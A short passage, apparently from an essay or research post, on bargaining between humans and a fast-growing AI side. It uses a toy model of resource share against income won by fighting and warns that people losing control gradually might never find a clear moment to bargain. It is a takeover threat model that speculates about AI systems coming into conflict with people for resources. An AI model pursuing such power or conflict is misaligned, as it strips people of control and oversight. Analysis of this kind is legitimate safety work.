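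That trust is hardest to establish when one side is growing faster, because in ten years that side may think the terms it would accept today are too generous. People would have more bargaining power while they still held a large share of resources. At m = 1, a side with 10% of resources can win 32% of income by fighting, while a side with 1% can win only 10%. But if people lost control gradually, there might be no obvious moment for them to start bargaining.
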